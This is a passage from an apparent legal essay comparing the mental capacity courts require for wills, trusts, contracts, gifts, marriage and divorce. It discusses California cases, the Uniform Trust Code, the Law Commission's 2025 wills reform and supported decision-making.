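Complicated drafting can also hide a fairly simple decision. The most striking effect of the 2008 trust was that it let Lois cut out Lintz's youngest child, whom he adored, and he could have understood that without following the tax provisions.

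Grover did not decide whether Lintz could have met the higher test, because the children had already won on undue influence. As with Joyce Smith's house money, the rules on pressure gave the protection that the rules on capacity had not. Lintz feared his wife and could not resist her over money. She had misinformed his lawyers about his wishes, and he signed the 2008 trust against his new lawyer's advice. The trial court had voided everything after the May 2005 amendment, and the appeal court left that order in place.

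### Lyle Greenway's divorce

*Marriage of Greenway* (O'Leary, 2013) places marriage on the same scale. Lyle Greenway, a 76-year-old retired dentist, wanted to end his marriage of 48 years. His wife, Joann, objected that he was mentally incompetent and that their son Kurt was controlling him. Kurt, also a dentist, had offered $400,000 for his father's practice, but his parents sold it to someone else for $520,000.

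All the experts agreed that Lyle had dementia, but they disagreed about how severe it was. Joann's two experts thought he could not exercise the judgment needed to end the marriage. His neurologist and a neuropsychologist thought he could. Lyle also testified for about half an hour, saying that he did not want to live with Joann and that counselling could not save the marriage. When her lawyer asked him how a guess differs from an estimate, he replied, "An estimate has got fact; a guess doesn't." On a cognitive test, he had said that trains and bicycles both have wheels, when the expected answer was that both are transportation. The trial judge thought Lyle's answer about estimates deserved as much weight as his wrong answer on the test, and granted the divorce.

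The appeal court upheld the decision. Presiding Justice O'Leary said that ending a marriage should require about as much capacity as beginning one. On her sliding scale, marriage requires the least capacity, a will requires more and a contract requires the most. She grouped trusts, gifts, property transfers and powers of attorney with contracts.

O'Leary said it was unclear why the thresholds differed, but suggested some reasons. Marriage is a fundamental right, and other laws protect spouses and their assets. A will cannot harm its maker during her lifetime, whereas a contract can harm both her and innocent people who have relied on it.

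If contracts require more capacity, courts will set more of them aside, and innocent people who relied on them will lose more often, so the need to protect those people does not support a high threshold. English law instead protects an honest buyer by holding the incapable seller to the bargain. California makes some contracts even easier to challenge. Under section 39 of its Civil Code, if a person is substantially unable to manage her money or to resist fraud or undue influence, the court presumes that she is of unsound mind, and whoever claims that she had the capacity to contract must prove it.

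The ranking also fits badly with O'Leary's statement that the required understanding "depends entirely on the complexity of the decision". Buying a sandwich is a contract but is much simpler than dividing an estate among five children. The ranking is a reasonable rough guide to typical weddings, wills and business deals, but sections 811 and 812 require a court to look at the actual decision.

Six months before he asked for a separation, Lyle had given a power of attorney over his finances to the family's accountant and one over his health care to Kurt. O'Leary thought these required a high level of capacity, so she relied on the ranking to treat them as evidence that he could also decide to end his marriage. This was sensible on the facts, since he gave similar reasons for both decisions, saying he did not want Joann controlling his care. But a person who can do a supposedly harder act cannot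 always do an easier one, as the appeal judges in *Park* recognised when they rejected a single scale.

Divorce also takes longer than a wedding, so a spouse may need to keep the required capacity for months. In a 2010 case that O'Leary discussed, a California court held that a person who has become incapacitated can continue a divorce only if she remains able to form and express the wish for it throughout the proceedings.

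### The Uniform Trust Code's fixed rule

Other American states have a simpler rule for revocable trusts. Section 601 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for state legislatures, requires the same capacity to create, amend, revoke or add property to a revocable trust as to make a will, however complicated the trust is. The Utah Code's *Capacity of settlor of revocable trust* (2025) uses the same wording. The ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25* reports that 36 states and other jurisdictions had adopted some version of the model by 2022, but California has not adopted it.

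The drafters reasoned that people use revocable trusts mainly as substitutes for wills. Creating an irrevocable trust requires the same capacity as giving the property away outright.

In 2010 a Kansas legislator, J. Robert Brookens, proposed replacing the rule with the standard for contracts. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Report of the Probate Law Advisory Committee on 2010 House Bill 2514* (2010) records his concern that people could use trusts to exploit the elderly. He said the two witnesses required for a will pay attention to the testator's capacity, but a trust has only a notary, who checks that the settlor signed it. The committee accepted that such abuse happens but rejected the bill, mainly because the existing rule had become a national standard. That reason did not address Brookens's concern, although requiring witnesses for trusts would do so more directly than raising the threshold.

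The rule also has a weakness that the drafters' reasoning does not address. A revocable trust, unlike a will, can put someone else in charge of the settlor's money while she is alive. If her mind then fails, she faces much the same danger as someone who has signed a power of attorney.

Michigan has adopted Section 601, but Greenleaf Trust reports that courts still often disagree about whether to use the standard for wills or for contracts when someone challenges another substitute for a will.

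### Signing a trust in California today

California's approach fits the test to the decision better, at least in principle. A man who raises his daughter's share from 30% to 40% does not have to understand tax planning, but one who turns his separate property into community property has to understand that his wife will own half of it. However, neither man can be sure which test a court will apply after his death, when he can no longer explain what he understood.

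Gilani (2025) points out in *Capacity standards in California trust litigation* that the choice of test often decides the case. According to *Old Concept, New Law* (2012), *Andersen* made the standard a question of fact, so each side can collect evidence for the standard it prefers. In *Estate of Beach CA2/5*, a California Courts of Appeal case, a litigant was still arguing that sections 810 to 812 applied to a trust signed in November 2010, the year before *Andersen*.

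The uncertainty already affects how lawyers draft. O'Grady (2026), in *Capacity and the Potential Consequences of Getting it Wrong for Estate Planning*, considers a client whose trust has many amendments. Her lawyer might want to restate the whole trust in one document. But a long restatement makes it easier to argue that she needed the capacity to contract, so another short amendment may be safer. This is perverse, because an elderly client may find one document easier to follow than a trust with ten amendments. If only the percentages have changed, she is making the same decision in both cases, and sections 811 and 812 concern that decision regardless of the document's length.

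A lawyer can reduce the risk by checking whether the client meets the higher test, because a client who passes it has little reason to worry about which test applies. O'Grady recommends interviewing the client in person without interested witnesses. If someone is likely to challenge the trust, he suggests a psychiatrist's report that refers to the relevant section, a second lawyer's opinion or a video of the signing. These precautions cost money, and they do less for someone who can meet only the test for wills. The beneficiaries may also have no claim against a lawyer who skips these precautions, because a California appeal court has held that a lawyer owes beneficiaries no duty to check the client's capacity.

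In 2012 the State Bar's trusts and estates section proposed using the will test for revocable trusts and for other transfers on death, such as life insurance. Its executive committee approved the proposal by only 19 votes to 11. Corey and colleagues expected critics to say the change would make vulnerable settlors easier to exploit, and replied that the law on undue influence and elder abuse offers better protection. *Lintz* supports that reply. But section 6100.5 still refers only to wills.

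They also rejected a dual standard, which would apply the contract test while the settlor is alive and the will test after her death, because an invalid trust could then become valid on the day she died. That objection is persuasive, but a court could avoid it by choosing the test for each term of a trust according to what the term does. The clause that gave Lois half of her husband's property during his lifetime could require the higher contract test, and the clauses about who inherited could require only the will test. This would be more predictable than judging the complexity of the whole document, though some trusts would be hard to divide. For example, a settlor might have agreed to share her property now only because her spouse promised to provide for her children in the trust later.

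## One test for every act: the Law Commission's 2025 proposal for wills

California judges choose between two tests according to what a document does, but in England two tests can apply to the same will. After a testator dies, courts use *Banks v Goodfellow* to decide whether she had capacity to make her will. If someone asks the Court of Protection to make a will for her while she is alive, that court uses the Mental Capacity Act to decide whether she can make one herself. In 2025 the Law Commission recommended using the Mental Capacity Act in both situations.

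### Passing one test and failing the other

A man who passes the *Banks* test but fails the test in the Mental Capacity Act can make a valid will, but the Court of Protection can decide that he lacks capacity and make a different will for him.

The opposite case is worse. If he passes the test in the Act but fails *Banks*, the Court of Protection cannot make a will for him, because under the Act he can make his own. But a court may find any will he signs invalid after his death. Mrs Justice Falk accepted in *Clitheroe v Bond* that, in theory, nobody could make a valid will for such a person. He cannot settle this during his lifetime either, because the Court of Protection has no power to rule that a will is valid.

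Parliament left room for this confusion. The Act's Code of Practice said that judges could adopt the new definition of capacity in wills cases if they thought it appropriate. In 2009 Mr Justice Lewison, who later decided Constance Simon's appeal, said that the Act had superseded *Banks*, and many lawyers agreed. A leading textbook on wills now calls the Code's statement "plainly wrong". A handbook for Court of Protection lawyers criticises the requirement that doctors and lawyers consider two tests for one living client.

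### Walker v Badmin and the reply

In the main decision against using the Act, *Walker v Badmin* (2014), Nicholas Strauss QC held that *Banks* still governed wills and that courts could not treat the Act as an optional restatement of it, because the two tests would sometimes give different results. In *Baker v Hewston* (2023), Judge Tindal agreed in the High Court that *Banks* governed but thought Strauss had exaggerated the differences. Tindal sat in both the Chancery Division, which hears disputes about wills, and the Court of Protection.

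The first difference is the burden of proof. Under the Act it stays on whoever denies capacity, but at common law it can move to the person relying on the will. Strauss thought this would rarely matter but could reverse the result if there was very little evidence. Tindal replied that only the evidential burden shifts at common law, and that it can shift under the Act too. This makes the difference smaller, but it remains when the evidence is evenly balanced.

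Strauss also pointed out that the relevant information under the Act includes reasonably foreseeable consequences, while *Simon v Byford* requires a testator to understand only the immediate ones. Tindal thought both rules set practical limits. The Supreme Court had required JB to consider another person because sex involves two people, but a testator acts alone and is free to make an unfair will. That is a good reason not to make testators justify their choices, but it doesn't show that the two limits are the same, since the deadlock in the Simon family company was quite foreseeable.

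Finally, Strauss thought the Act required a person to understand all the relevant information, which could include more than the matters listed in *Banks*. Tindal relied on the *RI* case, in which Mr Justice Poole said that a person granting a power of attorney need not understand every provision or possible consequence, and that the bar should not be too high.

Tindal then suggested how the tests could fit together. The first three parts of *Banks* (the nature of the will, the property and other people's claims) would be the relevant information under the Act. The fourth part, about disorders that influence the gifts, would correspond to the Act's requirement that an impairment cause the inability to decide. A judge would apply *Banks* and then check the result against the Act. If the results differed, the judge would reconsider, but *Banks* would prevail.

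The fourth part of the *Banks* test does not fit well with the Act, because under the Act the cause matters only if the person is unable to make the decision. In *Banks*, a disorder that poisons a testator's affections can invalidate the will even if he understands everything else.

### Stanley's wills

Tindal tested his approach on the wills of Stanley, the man who kept changing his mind about his son Martin. By then the parties had settled, but he still had to rule on the wills because Martin had taken no part in the case. He therefore reached his analysis without contested argument, and he offered it tentatively.

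The first will was the most difficult. In 2009 doctors diagnosed Stanley with frontal lobe dementia, and he spent most of September compulsorily detained in hospital. He had separated from his partner, Kathleen, and moved back in with his wife, Agnes. That December he signed a will leaving everything to his three children, without mentioning either woman. Nobody could produce evidence from the time about his instructions or what his solicitors had explained to him.

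Tindal held that this will was invalid because nobody had proved that Stanley had capacity. The Act presumes capacity, but he decided that the recent detention, the upheaval in Stanley's life and the omission of Agnes were enough to rebut that presumption.

This is the least convincing part of his reconciliation. Leaving everything to one's children is simple and ordinary, and Tindal thought the will was probably rational on its face. The evidence raised a doubt, but it is less clear that it proved Stanley could not understand such a will. A judge who found the evidence evenly balanced would reject the will under *Banks* but uphold it under the Act.

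Tindal upheld the later wills under both tests:

| Will | Main change | Evidence that Stanley had capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Half of his home to Kathleen's daughter Diane and half to Martin | His GP confirmed his capacity, and a solicitor explained the will by letter |
| June 2014 | Diane removed and most of the estate left to Agnes | A solicitor went through the will clause by clause, and Stanley wanted to save tax |
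| July 2017 | Martin removed | They had fallen out, and a dementia review that April had raised no concerns |
| October 2018 | Martin restored | Stanley told his solicitor that he had been having sleepless nights |
| May 2020 | Martin removed again | An experienced solicitor found Stanley alert and clear |

The 2014 will looked the most suspicious of these. After Kathleen died that April, Stanley gave Diane the deeds to the home in an envelope on which he had written that she should keep her half safe. Within two weeks of the death, he instructed solicitors to draft a will that left her nothing. A week after he signed the final version, someone contacted the police about his odd behaviour. Tindal called his treatment of Diane callous but found his reasons rational. The biggest difference between this will and the 2009 one was the solicitor's detailed notes.

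The evidence for the 2020 will was weaker than it looks in the table. Stanley had gone to a new solicitor because his previous firm wanted a capacity assessment and he refused. The new solicitor admitted that, in hindsight, he should have obtained one.

The tests gave the same result for these five wills because there was fairly good evidence that Stanley understood them, so we can infer little about how often the tests would agree in harder cases.

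### The recommendation and the draft Bill

The Law Commission called having two tests of capacity to make a will "unprincipled and confusing". It said the two tests exist for purely historical reasons, and that the test should not depend on who assesses the testator or when. It recommended applying the Mental Capacity Act 2005, including its presumption of capacity, to every assessment of testamentary capacity, before or after the testator's death.

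The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law Volume II* (2025) contains a draft Bill to replace the Wills Act 1837. Clause 2 requires a testator aged 16 or over to have capacity when she makes the will. Under clause 23(3), as quoted by the Society of Will Writers, references to capacity "are to be read in accordance with the Mental Capacity Act 2005".

The Bill also preserves a version of the rule in *Parker v Felgate* for testators who lose capacity after giving instructions. Clause 4 expressly requires that those instructions still reflect the testator's intentions when she makes the will.

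The *Banks* test would remain as guidance. The Commission wants the Act's Code of Practice to explain its parts, and expects the case law to help courts decide what information is relevant to a will. A code of practice would also replace the golden rule, and anyone who prepares wills professionally would have to take the code into account. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Will-Making Capacity* quotes the Commission's hope in 2017 that this approach could "maintain the virtues" of *Banks* while avoiding its technical problems.

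The Commission accepts that some borderline cases would be decided differently. The Act might require more of a testator who cannot understand the collateral consequences of her will, and less of one whose illness has changed his feelings and values. The Commission thinks the overall standard would be neither higher nor lower, "just slightly different".

That second change could matter. Suppose dementia makes a man cold towards his wife of 40 years. He knows what he owns, remembers that she looked after him and can explain why he is leaving everything to a neighbour, but he would never have done so before he became ill. Under *Banks*, a court could find that the disease had poisoned his affections. It is harder to say under the Act that he cannot use or weigh the information, because he does weigh it, but his feelings have changed.

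Bedford and Brook (2024), in *Reform of testamentary capacity*, criticised the Commission's proposal partly for this reason. Sloan (2025), in *Borkowski's Law of Succession*, quotes their view that *Banks* deals better with "the authenticity of the decision" and the testator's "emotional competence". They also see a tension between the value-neutral Act and the moral claims a testator must consider under *Banks*. The Code could include guidance on looking for changed affections, but guidance cannot make a testator incapable if he passes the Act's test.

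The more lenient result has some merit, because people's feelings change for many reasons, and a judge who tries to identify the authentic ones may simply prefer the earlier will. But if the husband's new attitude is clearly a symptom of his disease, the law should be able to take that into account. Parliament would do better to settle this in the Bill than to leave it to the Code.

### What the lawyers objected to

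When the Commission first proposed the change in 2017, *Making a Will* (Kerridge, Sparkes and colleagues, 2017) opposed it on behalf of the Society of Legal Scholars. The paper argued that Parliament had designed the Act for managing the affairs of living people, and that requiring testators to understand all the relevant information would make it harder for elderly people to make wills. It also argued that the duty to retain information suited continuing tasks better than a single act, and that the Act's focus on best interests was the wrong starting point for a will.

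The last two points are weak. A person needs to retain the information only long enough to make the decision, and best interests matter only after someone has found that she lacks capacity. The worry about relevant information is more serious, but the Commission's plan to base that information on *Banks* would largely resolve it.

Kerridge and colleagues' practical objections are stronger. Solicitors can structure an interview around the parts of *Banks*, asking a client what she owns and who might expect to inherit. The Act's general wording gives them less help. Kerridge and colleagues also warned that litigation is now so expensive that courts would have fewer chances to correct problems caused by a new test. Putting *Banks* in the Code would preserve the interview questions but would not make litigation cheaper.

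The Bar Council, which represents barristers, called the proposal "misconceived" in *Making a Will* (2017). It saw no real conflict between the tests. If the Court of Protection makes a will for someone who lacks capacity, nobody can later challenge that will for lack of capacity. If the court finds that the person has capacity, they can make their own will, and a later challenge will probably fail unless new evidence emerges.

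This assumes the two tests would give the same answer. The husband whose illness changed his feelings might have capacity under the Act, in which case the Court of Protection could not make a will for him. But his own will might later fail under *Banks*. The Bar Council is probably right that such cases are rare.

The Bar Council's next objection concerned the Act's rule that help must come before any finding of incapacity. It feared that, after a testator's death, this rule could lead to the absurd result of upholding a will because nobody had given her enough help to understand it. But the Commission had explained in 1995 that its draft requirement for an explanation was meant for findings of incapacity that would affect future decisions. After a death, a court could instead ask whether the testator would have understood with proper help, much as it already does at common law. It would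 be safer to state this in the Bill.

The Bar Council also thought a presumption of capacity "may be a mockery" once the testator is dead. While she is alive, the presumption stops other people from taking decisions away from her, but by the time she dies she has already made the will. The Law Commission answered that the presumption would make little difference in most disputes, because the case law already contains a similar one and courts decide on all the evidence where they can. That is probably true, but the presumption would matter in disputes like the one over Stanley's 2009 will, where a vulnerable person signed and nobody kept proper records.

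Finally, the Bar Council asked why the Code should include *Banks*, since assessors should not use it if it is the wrong test and Parliament should keep it if it is the right one. The Commission can fairly reply that the Act sets a general test and *Banks* lists the facts to which it applies. This reply works for the first three parts of *Banks* but not the fourth, which is more than a list of facts.

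### One test, different thresholds

Under a single test, the threshold would still vary from act to act, because the relevant information would differ. Someone who forgets which bank accounts she has, but knows and trusts her sister, might lack the capacity to make a will and still be able to appoint her sister as her attorney.

The information can also vary between two acts of the same kind. Mr Justice Munby gave the example of a patient who can consent to a simple medical procedure but not to a complex one. Similarly, a woman might have the capacity to leave everything to her husband but not to set up a trust that gives him an income and divides the capital among his children and hers.

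Tindal thought the relevant information for a will should be less extensive than for a power of attorney, because a will has few consequences for the person who makes it. So a court applying the Act can still set a lower threshold for one act than for another, but it must do so by identifying what the person needs to know.

The proposal covers only wills, so under *Kicks* the common law would still govern disputes about completed gifts. A gift of someone's only valuable asset requires as much understanding as a will, and judges would have to decide whether to judge that understanding by the *Banks* test or by the Mental Capacity Act.

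### Where the government stands

The government welcomed the report in May 2025. *Making a will in the 21st century*, a guide by the law firm Foot Anstey, said the government was due to give an interim response by mid-November 2025 and a full one by May 2026. In June 2026 the minister, Sarah Sackman, was still promising to respond "in due course".

A House of Lords committee wrote to Sackman that autumn to complain about the delay, and its chair said that "the course is now due" (Rose, 2026, *Peers pressure government over electronic wills inaction*). Sackman replied in November that work was "actively progressing" and that the government would publish its formal response as soon as possible (Rose, 2026, *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*). She dealt mainly with electronic wills and did not say whether the government accepted the recommendation on capacity. For now,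 *Banks* remains the test for a completed will.

### Support instead of a test

All these lawyers accept that courts may reject a will because the testator could not understand it well enough. The CRPD Committee disagrees in its General Comment No. 1, which distinguishes legal capacity, the right to hold and exercise legal rights, from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills. In the Committee's view, poor decision-making skills never justify taking away legal capacity.

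The Committee objected that states apply functional tests in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that these tests assume an assessor can accurately judge how someone's mind works. It wanted states to give people support instead, such as accessible information or help from someone they trust. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on what they think is best for her.

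*Madness, mobility and modernisation*, an article by the Australian law firm Bartier Perry, describes the same argument about wills, that the rules on testamentary capacity discriminate against people with dementia and other impairments and should be replaced with supported decision-making or abolished.

The Committee's doubts about assessment are reasonable, given how often experts disagree. But critics, including some psychiatrists, say its approach could leave people unprotected when illness distorts their decisions. They also point out that when someone cannot express any wish, a person who interprets her preferences is still deciding for her.

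Wills raise a further problem, because nobody can support a testator after her death. Without a capacity test, courts would have to rely on undue influence and on knowledge and approval. These would not have helped the daughter in *Dew v Clark*, whose father thought she was the devil incarnate. He knew what his will said, and his delusion did not come from anyone's pressure. A supporter of the Committee could reply that healthy parents also disinherit children because of false beliefs, and courts uphold their wills. But most false beliefs can change in response to evidence, and it is harsh for a daughter to lose her inheritance because of one that illness has fixed in her father's mind.

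Ireland has chosen a middle course. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since 2023, keeps a functional test, but a person can fail it without having an impairment of the mind or brain. The Act also replaces the best interests standard with a duty to follow the person's will and preferences as far as practicable.

The Irish Act provides several levels of support. A person can appoint an assistant to help her gather and understand information but still make the decision herself. If she needs more help, she can appoint a co-decision-maker and decide jointly with that person. If that is not enough, a court can appoint a representative to decide for her. The Committee would object to this last step, but a representative is for people who cannot decide however much support they get. Even Ireland does not have one test for every act, because its statute does not change the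 existing law on capacity to marry.

An assistant could help someone making a will, for example by going through her property with her to list it before she sees a solicitor. A co-decision-maker would be harder to justify, since a will should express one person's wishes and the helper may hope to inherit. In 2017 the Law Commission asked whether the law should stop supporters from benefiting under the will. The Bar Council opposed a formal scheme and said some solicitors already provided this support very well. According to Sloan, the Commission now recommends that any supported decision-making scheme the government introduces should cover wills too.

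## How courts set the bar: the cases compared

The table compares five acts under current English law on the five features that can vary.

| Act | What the person must be able to understand | How well | Who has to prove what | If she lacked capacity | Formalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will | What the will does, roughly what she owns and who has claims on her; no disorder may shape the gifts | High, according to several judges | The challenger must raise a real doubt, and whoever relies on the will must then prove capacity | Void | Writing, signature and two witnesses |
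| Contract | The general nature of the transaction | Depends on the transaction | Whoever wants to escape must prove incapacity and the other party's knowledge | Voidable, if the other party knew or ought to have known | Usually none |
| Gift | That the property will no longer be hers; for a large gift, also other people's claims and her own future needs | Low for a trivial gift, as high as for a will if it is her only valuable asset | The challenger, though the recipient may have to answer strong evidence | Void in *Re Beaney*, voidable in a 2026 case | Depend on the property |
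| Marriage | What marriage is and what spouses normally owe each other; judges disagree about what else | Low | Whoever denies capacity | Voidable, but her earlier will stays revoked | Notice and a ceremony |
| Lasting power of attorney | Who the attorneys are, what they can do and when, her right to revoke, and the pros and cons | Generally, without knowing every provision | Whoever denies capacity | Never valid | Writing, a witness, a certificate and registration |

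The acts rank differently depending on the column. A contract is the hardest to get out of, and a lasting power of attorney requires the most formalities. When judges say that one act needs more capacity than another, they are usually comparing only what the person must understand and how well.

Comparing only how much understanding courts require can be misleading, because the burden of proof may matter just as much. *Mental Illness and the Law of Contracts* (Brucken, Genger and colleagues, 1959) found that some American courts wanted "clear and convincing" evidence of incapacity from anyone trying to escape a contract. A court that requires a lot of understanding but also strong proof of incapacity may set aside fewer contracts than one that requires less of both.

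### Wills at the top or below contracts

American judges commonly say that a will requires less capacity than a contract. Milton Green, a law professor at the University of Colorado, collected examples from California, Georgia, Iowa and Kentucky in *Judicial Tests of Mental Incompetency* (1941). In 1849, a Georgia court remarked that "a mere glimmering of reason" seemed to be enough for a will. Green noted that one might have expected the opposite, since statutes expressly required testators to have a sound mind and memory but usually did not require this of people making contracts.

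The American view has lasted. In *"Sufficient" Capacity* (2006), Radford and Frolik surveyed the standards for wills, trusts, gifts, powers of attorney and contracts. They described a spectrum on which more complex acts require more capacity, and put wills below contracts.

English judges have said the reverse. In *Boughton v Knight* (1873), three years after *Banks v Goodfellow*, Sir James Hannen told the jury that a will requires the highest degree of mental soundness, because a testator has to survey a wider range of facts than someone who is marrying or making a contract. *Sir James Hannen on Testamentary Capacity* printed part of his summing-up. The jury found that the testator had not been of sound mind.

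In the same tradition, Nourse said in *Re Beaney* that a will always requires a high degree of understanding. The Ontario judge in *Calvert* likewise said that making a will had been placed highest. She cited *Park*, but that case is awkward authority for any ranking because Lord Justice Hodson said in the appeal that there was no sliding scale.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. Nourse compared wills with gifts, including trivial gifts, while American judges usually have in mind a contract between people who are each looking after their own interests. Guttmacher and Weihofen (1952), in *Mental Incompetency*, cite a Kentucky case in which the court said that such a contract requires more capacity than a gift. They also point out that selling a large business takes very different judgment from selling a car whose maximum price anyone can look up. Making a simple will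 is easier than selling the business, but making a complicated one is harder than selling the car.

The examples can't explain all of it, because Hannen and the American judges meant their rankings to apply generally. But they also seem to have ranked different things. Hannen reasoned that a testator has more to think about, while American judges have often focused more on how roughly she may think about it. In 1907 a Georgia court required a testator to keep in mind her property, the people around her, those with natural claims on her and whatever had interested her most, but only "in a general way". In contract cases, courts in Arkansas and Illinois asked whether the person could protect her own interests, which a testator does not need to do. A will may therefore involve more facts than most contracts but require a less exact grasp of them.

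The cases are less tidy than this suggests. Green also found a later Georgia decision that required "a clear and full understanding", and Pennsylvania judges who expected testators to have full and intelligent knowledge of their property. The Pennsylvania judges offset this high standard by requiring the challenger to prove incapacity by the manifest weight of the evidence.

### Cases in which the ranking mattered

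The best-known statements that wills require the most capacity made little difference to the outcomes of the cases. The jury in *Boughton* had only a will to consider, and we cannot tell from its verdict whether the will would have been upheld under a lower standard. Mrs Beaney could not understand even that she was giving her house away, so her gift would have failed almost any test. *Calvert* was about separation and divorce rather than a will.

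The American ranking did decide a Colorado case, *James v James* (1929), which Green describes. One court had already found that a man lacked the capacity to make a will. Another court held that he therefore lacked the capacity to make a contract too, since making a will is easier.

That conclusion does not follow even from Colorado's own test for wills, because a man who failed it might still have understood the sale of a horse. A 1910 decision there required a testator to know the extent and value of his property, the names of the people with natural claims on him, how they had treated him and what they needed. He also had to remember all this long enough to have the will prepared.

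According to Brucken and colleagues, the court in *Meister v Finley* (Oregon, 1956) thought that evidence of everyday business, such as collecting rent, was enough to uphold a will but not a deed.

The British Columbia court's reasoning about Mrs Stotland was safer. It inferred that she could decide to separate because she could probably instruct a lawyer about her divorce. A woman who can tell her lawyer what she wants from a divorce must already know that she wants to leave her husband. Capacity for one act proves capacity for another only if the first requires everything the second does. Neither a will nor a business contract meets that test for the other, because only the will requires her to consider her relatives and only the contract requires her to consider the price.

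Some judges have used the ranking more carefully, by asking which act a document most resembles. In a 1917 Kentucky case, a deed gave the recipient nothing until the grantor died, so the court did not require the capacity needed for an ordinary bargain. In 1936 an Illinois court held that a statute voiding the contracts of people already found incompetent did not cover a change of beneficiary on a life insurance policy, because the change was more like making a will. Justice Suzukawa reasoned similarly about Wayne Andersen's trust amendments, though he upheld a finding that Andersen lacked the capacity to change his insurance.

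### What might explain the thresholds

Judges most often explain differences in the capacity required by the complexity of the act. This works well within a single kind of act, where it explains why giving a guarantee requires more capacity than buying groceries, and why a California court treated Robert Lintz's trusts differently from Andersen's amendments. It works less well between different kinds of act. California uses the same test for a one-line will and a very elaborate one, and in England a woman can give her son control over investments that she does not understand. Radford and Frolik's spectrum has the same problem.

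The size of the transaction relative to the person's means explains Nourse's scale and most of the decisions on gifts after *Re Beaney*, though courts upheld Roland Blythe's gift of 45% of his wealth and not Jeanne MacDougall's gift of a smaller share. It doesn't help explain the threshold for wills, which usually dispose of everything whatever the estate is worth. Nor does it explain contracts very well, because someone who sells her only house for its full price has dealt with nearly all her wealth without becoming poorer.

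The ability to change one's mind later helps explain why the Uniform Trust Code treats revocable trusts like wills and irrevocable ones like gifts. It also fits Ontario's strict rules for a power of attorney that allows force against the donor and is hard for her to cancel. But Nourse required no more of a woman giving away her only house than of a testator, even though she could not revoke the gift as a testator can revoke a will.

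Considering who bears the loss can support either a low or a high threshold for wills, which may be one source of the conflict over them. Concern for the person making the will supports a low threshold, because she will be dead when it takes effect. Presiding Justice O'Leary gave this reason in *Greenway*. But her family bears the loss, so concern for them supports a high threshold. Green thought that many American courts set wills aside to protect a testator's dependants, yet those courts generally kept the threshold low. This factor can therefore explain either ranking, but a judge can't use it to choose between them.

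Other people's reliance explains the effect of incapacity much better than it explains the threshold. It is why Hart could keep Jack O'Connor's farmland. Brucken and colleagues report that in 1953 a Florida court refused to let a woman escape a contract she had already made, but declared her incompetent and appointed a guardian to manage her property from then on. The other party had relied on that contract, while no one had yet relied on any she might make later.

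Once a court has appointed a guardian, American judges usually stop protecting the other party to a contract. Guttmacher and Weihofen explain that contracts made by someone under guardianship are void even if the other party did not know about the guardianship, because a guardian cannot look after an estate that the person can still sign away. Yet courts in Indiana and Oregon held that such a person might still make a valid will. A will does not interfere with what the guardian does while the person is alive, which explains the difference better than the complexity of the transactions does.

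The importance of the freedom at stake supports a low threshold for marriage, divorce and choosing an attorney, but it explains the threshold for wills less well. Cockburn highly valued the freedom to make a will, yet three years later Hannen set the highest threshold for wills.

### Grave consequences and a low bar

Marriage is the hardest act for most of these explanations to account for. Even judges who disagree about wills tend to say that marriage requires the least capacity, or close to it. Hannen, for example, called marriage a very simple contract in *Durham v Durham*. The Hong Kong legal guide CLIC reports a 2020 judgment that marrying requires less capacity than managing one's affairs, making a will or instructing a lawyer.

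Marriage is simple only if a court ignores most of its legal and financial effects. Those effects can be very large relative to the couple's means. Marriage can also revoke a will, and divorce does not restore it. The spouse and the spouse's children can both lose a great deal. The threshold for marriage should be high by the standards courts apply to large gifts.

The low threshold for marriage makes more sense as a way to avoid the harm of a wrong refusal, because nobody can marry on another person's behalf. The same concern helps to justify *Re K*, but it does not explain *Boughton*. In 1873 no English court could make a will for someone who lacked capacity, so a wrong refusal was just as final, yet Hannen still demanded the highest degree of soundness of mind.

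A higher threshold might also do little to prevent bad marriages. Guttmacher and Weihofen describe Leroy Ruckles, a shy labourer of borderline intelligence. His sister's friend Agnes suggested marriage on the day they met, and he gave in after the two women had pressed him for a few weeks. Agnes drank heavily and abused him, and five months after the wedding he strangled her. Guttmacher and Weihofen thought the marriage was almost certainly valid, and complained that the law tests intellect but neglects temperament and emotion.

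Ruckles presumably knew what marriage was, but he could not say no to two determined women, and harder questions about a husband's duties would not have revealed that to a court. Radford and Frolik make a related point about wills. They say that American courts use the doctrine of undue influence to set aside the will of a person who has enough capacity to make one but too little to resist pressure. This lets courts keep the capacity threshold low while still protecting people who are easily led. English courts apply a stricter test for undue influence in wills, which may be one reason some English judges want a higher capacity threshold.

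### Whether judges do what they say

This comparison assumes that judges decide cases by applying the tests they state, which Green doubted. He found that courts in the same state kept changing the wording of their tests. In five decisions between 1866 and 1932, for example, Illinois courts added and dropped elements such as "fully comprehending" the act or the ability to handle ordinary business.

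In one California case, an injured man accepted $217 to give up his claim, partly because of false statements. A jury valued his injuries at $7,500. The court asked whether he had dealt with the contract "with a full understanding of his rights". Green observed that hardly any contract could pass that test if judges applied it strictly. The court also had four other grounds for setting the agreement aside. Green concluded in 1941 that the official tests had become "largely a matter of ritual".

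Green tried to identify the real test of competence in a 1944 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. *Contractual and Donative Capacity* (Meiklejohn, 1989) reports that he read reported cases, nearly all of them appeals, and sorted the evidence into four groups. In rising order of importance, these were the person's strange behaviour, witnesses' opinions about competence, physical condition and habits, and the moral aspects of the transaction. The last group included independent advice, relationships of trust, undue influence, fraud and secrecy. But Green called the abnormality of the transaction "of controlling importance".

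Green thought that judges in business cases asked whether someone had taken advantage of a neighbour or customer. In cases about gifts and wills, they asked whether the person had provided for the family, rewarded people who deserved it and avoided reckless generosity. They tended to find capacity if the result looked like something a reasonably competent person might have chosen. Green thought this usually led to fair results, and he wanted judges to discuss fairness openly so that lawyers could predict their decisions.

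*Simmons First National Bank v Luzader* (1969), which Meiklejohn discusses, fits this account well. Yarbrough, an 84-year-old Arkansas man whose wife had died three days earlier, agreed that his nephew Dewey Luzader and Luzader's wife would receive $12,000 on his death if they gave him a home for life. A savings officer who had met him two days before he signed thought he did not know how much money he had and had been unable to handle business for two years. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the contract. It noted that nobody had produced medical evidence of incapacity, but also that Yarbrough had long wanted to live with the couple, had no wife or children to provide for, and had promised them little more than a quarter of his estate.

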